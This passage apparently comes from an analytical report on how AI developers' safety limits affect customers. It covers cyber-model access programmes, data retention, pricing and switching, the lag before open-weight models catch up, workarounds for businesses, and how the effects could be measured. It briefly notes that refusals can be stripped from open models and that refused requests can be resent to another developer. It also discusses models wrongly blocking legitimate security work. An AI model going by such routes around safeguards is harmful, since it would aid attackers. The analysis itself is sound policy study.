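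Infobae noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would remove unpatched flaws from the training data or let staff read the sessions. The Decoder linked the angry reaction to an earlier dispute. Two mathematicians had uploaded drafts on the Navier–Stokes equations to Codex shortly before OpenAI presented its own proof, and OpenAI denied training on their data. Some security researchers said they would leave Daybreak, but there is no count of how many did.

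Anthropic faced the same conflict over data when it decided to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the decision would be "unpopular" and could seriously harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic expected to lose customers over the rule, but it doesn't show that any left. Later arrangements let some customers use Fable with zero data retention, which has probably reduced the number who would leave.

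Human review is probably the largest compliance cost for businesses that make decisions about people, as with the insurer that needed 20 reviewers. Usage policies cause only part of that cost. Many insurers and banks would keep some reviewers without them, because the law requires it or because mistakes are expensive.

### Price and switching

In August the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. Willison compared the story with data from Ramp, a business credit card company that uses billing data from 70,000 companies to estimate which AI models they buy. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 8.0 per cent of spending in Ramp's breakdown of Anthropic models, compared with 28.0 per cent for Opus 4.8, 8.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 6.9 per cent for Opus 4.6.

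Willison thought these figures supported the idea that Fable's cost had made it less popular. They probably overstate how much customers used Fable, because they measure spending and each Fable request costs more. The ten shares he lists also add up to only 63 per cent, so more than a third of the spending is missing.

July was also unusual because Fable 5 had just returned from its suspension, with a stricter classifier and limits on subscribers' use. Its data retention rule kept some businesses from using it. Along with its price, government action, scarce computing capacity and Anthropic's own limits may have reduced Fable's share.

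Price is still the most likely main reason customers avoided Fable. At launch, its classifiers intervened in only a small share of sessions, whereas every customer paid the higher price. Those who avoided Fable do not seem to have abandoned Anthropic in large numbers, since the company's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to as much as $65 billion in July, according to figures Willison collected.

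Willison's behaviour shows how easily a small developer can switch models to save money. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent, making it cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Willison moved one of his demonstration sites from Gemini to Luna the same day, and no safety limit played a part in the decision.

Cases in which a limit caused a customer to switch are harder to find. In a forum post from August 2025, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer complained that OpenAI had refused them access to its advanced models after confirming their identity. The customer said their projects had stopped and they were moving to competitors. If the account is accurate, the reason for the move was access, not price. But this is a single complaint, and it concerns an identity check that OpenAI applied to its advanced models in general.

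Limits can also discourage customers from switching providers. A penetration-testing firm that has spent weeks getting approval from Anthropic would have to apply separately to OpenAI, buy different security keys or change its network, and learn which OpenAI models still refuse its work. It might stay with Anthropic even if OpenAI's model were better or cheaper, so a low switching rate doesn't show that customers are content with the limits.

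### What a head start is worth

A customer refused by every developer can still download an open-weight model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were generally about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that they were four to seven months behind in cyber ability.

The lag between closed and open models is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open model matching it. Its measured length depends on the tests used. If a developer has tuned an open model to well-known tests, the lag in real work will be longer than the lag in test scores. Open models are also further behind the best models in existence than behind the best models on sale, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep some of their strongest models to themselves.

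Suppose a defender gets a restricted model on its first day and needs 30 days to find a serious flaw. The software's maintainers then take the usual maximum of 90 days to patch it. If an open model catches up after four months, attackers can begin looking for the flaw just as the patch comes out, before anyone has had time to install it. If the open model takes seven months, users have about three months to install the patch. If maintainers instead patch the flaw in two weeks, the average for serious flaws in Anthropic's scan of open-source software, users have about 11 weeks even with a four-month lag.

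Restricted access can help a great deal with flaws that defenders find early and patch quickly, but it helps less with software that nobody maintains or hospital equipment that staff cannot easily take offline to update.

The restriction also helps customers less when they get access late. Most security firms could not apply for a Mythos model until October, six months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners. That delay is close to the upper end of the Institute's estimate. The firms did get a newer and stronger model than the partners had used in April, so it was not necessarily one an attacker could already download. But for those six months they lacked the head start the restriction was meant to provide.

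Once a comparable open model can be downloaded, restricting an older closed model no longer keeps its abilities from a determined attacker, because anyone running an open model can remove its refusals. Security professionals complained to Fernholz that the limits hamper their work while criminals use such altered models. At that point, restricting the older model mainly inconveniences honest users, which is a good reason for the developer to relax the restriction. Restricting the developer's newest model can still be worthwhile, because open models have not yet matched it.

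Honest customers could also switch to open models. A penetration tester could run one on the firm's own servers, which would avoid both refusals and the dispute over training data. The tester would have to accept a less capable model, pay for the hardware and build any safeguards the client wanted. The number of testers who do this is unknown.

Many companies want to keep the option of using open-weight models. An open letter dated 24 July, eventually signed by 235 companies including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Customers had just seen an example when Fable 5 was suspended. Anthropic did not sign. In its reply three days later, it warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but denied ever having called for a ban on open-weight models.

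Anthropic also asked for action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another company's model. The letter had defended distillation as an ordinary technique. The outcome matters to customers because distillation can give them cheaper alternatives sooner, but it can also shorten the time defenders have to prepare.

### How customers adapt

The penetration-testing start-up described in the first section can reduce most of these effects, but each measure takes work. It would start with a business account, which avoids OpenAI's rule on training data and keeps API access to Daybreak Blue. KIberblick also advises firms to state in client contracts which accounts and tools may handle client data.

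The start-up would then split its work into two projects. One would use the approved access for the start-up's own security research. The other would run the product its customers use on a standard model, because OpenAI forbids turning on Daybreak for traffic from outside users. This separation also makes it less likely that a mistake by one of the start-up's customers would put its special access at risk.

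A security testing firm's software should record which model answered each request and handle blocks as routine. If the standard model refuses to explain a flaw, the software can save the work done so far and pass it to a human tester. OpenAI asks customers who dispute a block for the exact error message, the model, the time and the request's identifier. It tells them not to include exploit targets or third parties' confidential data, so the firm must be able to describe the task without revealing its client.

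A second supplier protects the firm against a suspension or a price rise, but less well against refusals, because both suppliers' models are likely to block the same requests for exploits. If each model wrongly blocked 5 per cent of requests at random, both would block only 0.25 per cent, but the overlap probably makes the real share higher. An attacker would also send every refused request to another developer, so the firm should do this only for work that its client has authorised and keep a record of the permission.

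The start-up could instead sell a narrower product that reviews code and suggests patches, which would need fewer of the abilities that model developers restrict. But customers can already buy such tools from those developers. OpenAI's Codex plugin scans code and prepares patches for review, and Claude Security does similar work, so the start-up would be competing with its own suppliers.

Businesses that cannot get approval can hire one of OpenAI's approved partners. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* names Accenture as one of them. A small hospital can get some of the benefit this way without applying, but it has to pay the partner and trust it with the hospital's systems.

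The lending start-up can hold each recommendation in a queue until a loan officer accepts or changes it. If it adds a second model as a backup, it has to follow both developers' rules or switch rules when it switches models. Using the stricter rule for everything is simpler, but the start-up then loses any exemption that only one developer offers. It could narrow the product so that no reviewer is needed, but the product would then be worth less to the bank.

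Customers have to repeat some of this work when the models change. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and tells customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. An organisation with access only to the old model needs a new approval before it can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. A large bank can assign staff to manage such changes, but at a five-person start-up it may take one person away from the product for days.

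### How to measure the effects

A sound study of how a limit affects customers would give similar customers the same model at the same price, with and without the limit, and measure their finished work. For security teams, it could measure how many real flaws they fixed, how long each fix took and what it cost. Counting refusals is not enough, because a user may get round a refusal in ten seconds or abandon a week's work over it.

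A developer could use its waiting list to study how access limits affect customers. It would randomly choose some qualified applicants to admit this month and others to admit three months later, then compare the two groups. If it admitted applicants by merit instead, the first group would probably be more skilled to begin with. The developer would also need to count misuse in both groups, because a study that measured only the effects on customers could make removing every safeguard look like an improvement.

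OpenAI's November change allows a rougher test, because individuals lost API access to Daybreak Blue on the 20th while businesses kept it. A researcher could compare how many confirmed flaws each group reported before and after that date. The comparison would be imperfect, because some individuals would have moved to Codex or opened business accounts, and new models came out in the same month. Still, if reports from individuals fell sharply while those from businesses held steady, the limit would be the most likely cause.

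Researchers could study human review by having some claims handlers check every AI recommendation before it takes effect while others handle only appeals. They could then compare a sample of both groups' decisions with the full files to measure how many claims were wrongly denied, along with the salary costs of each approach.

Nobody appears to have published a study of either kind. The comparisons between Fable and Mythos, and between GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Blue access, come closest because the underlying model stays the same. But developers ran or published these comparisons, which measure performance on set tasks. Ramp's data records what real businesses bought, but not why.
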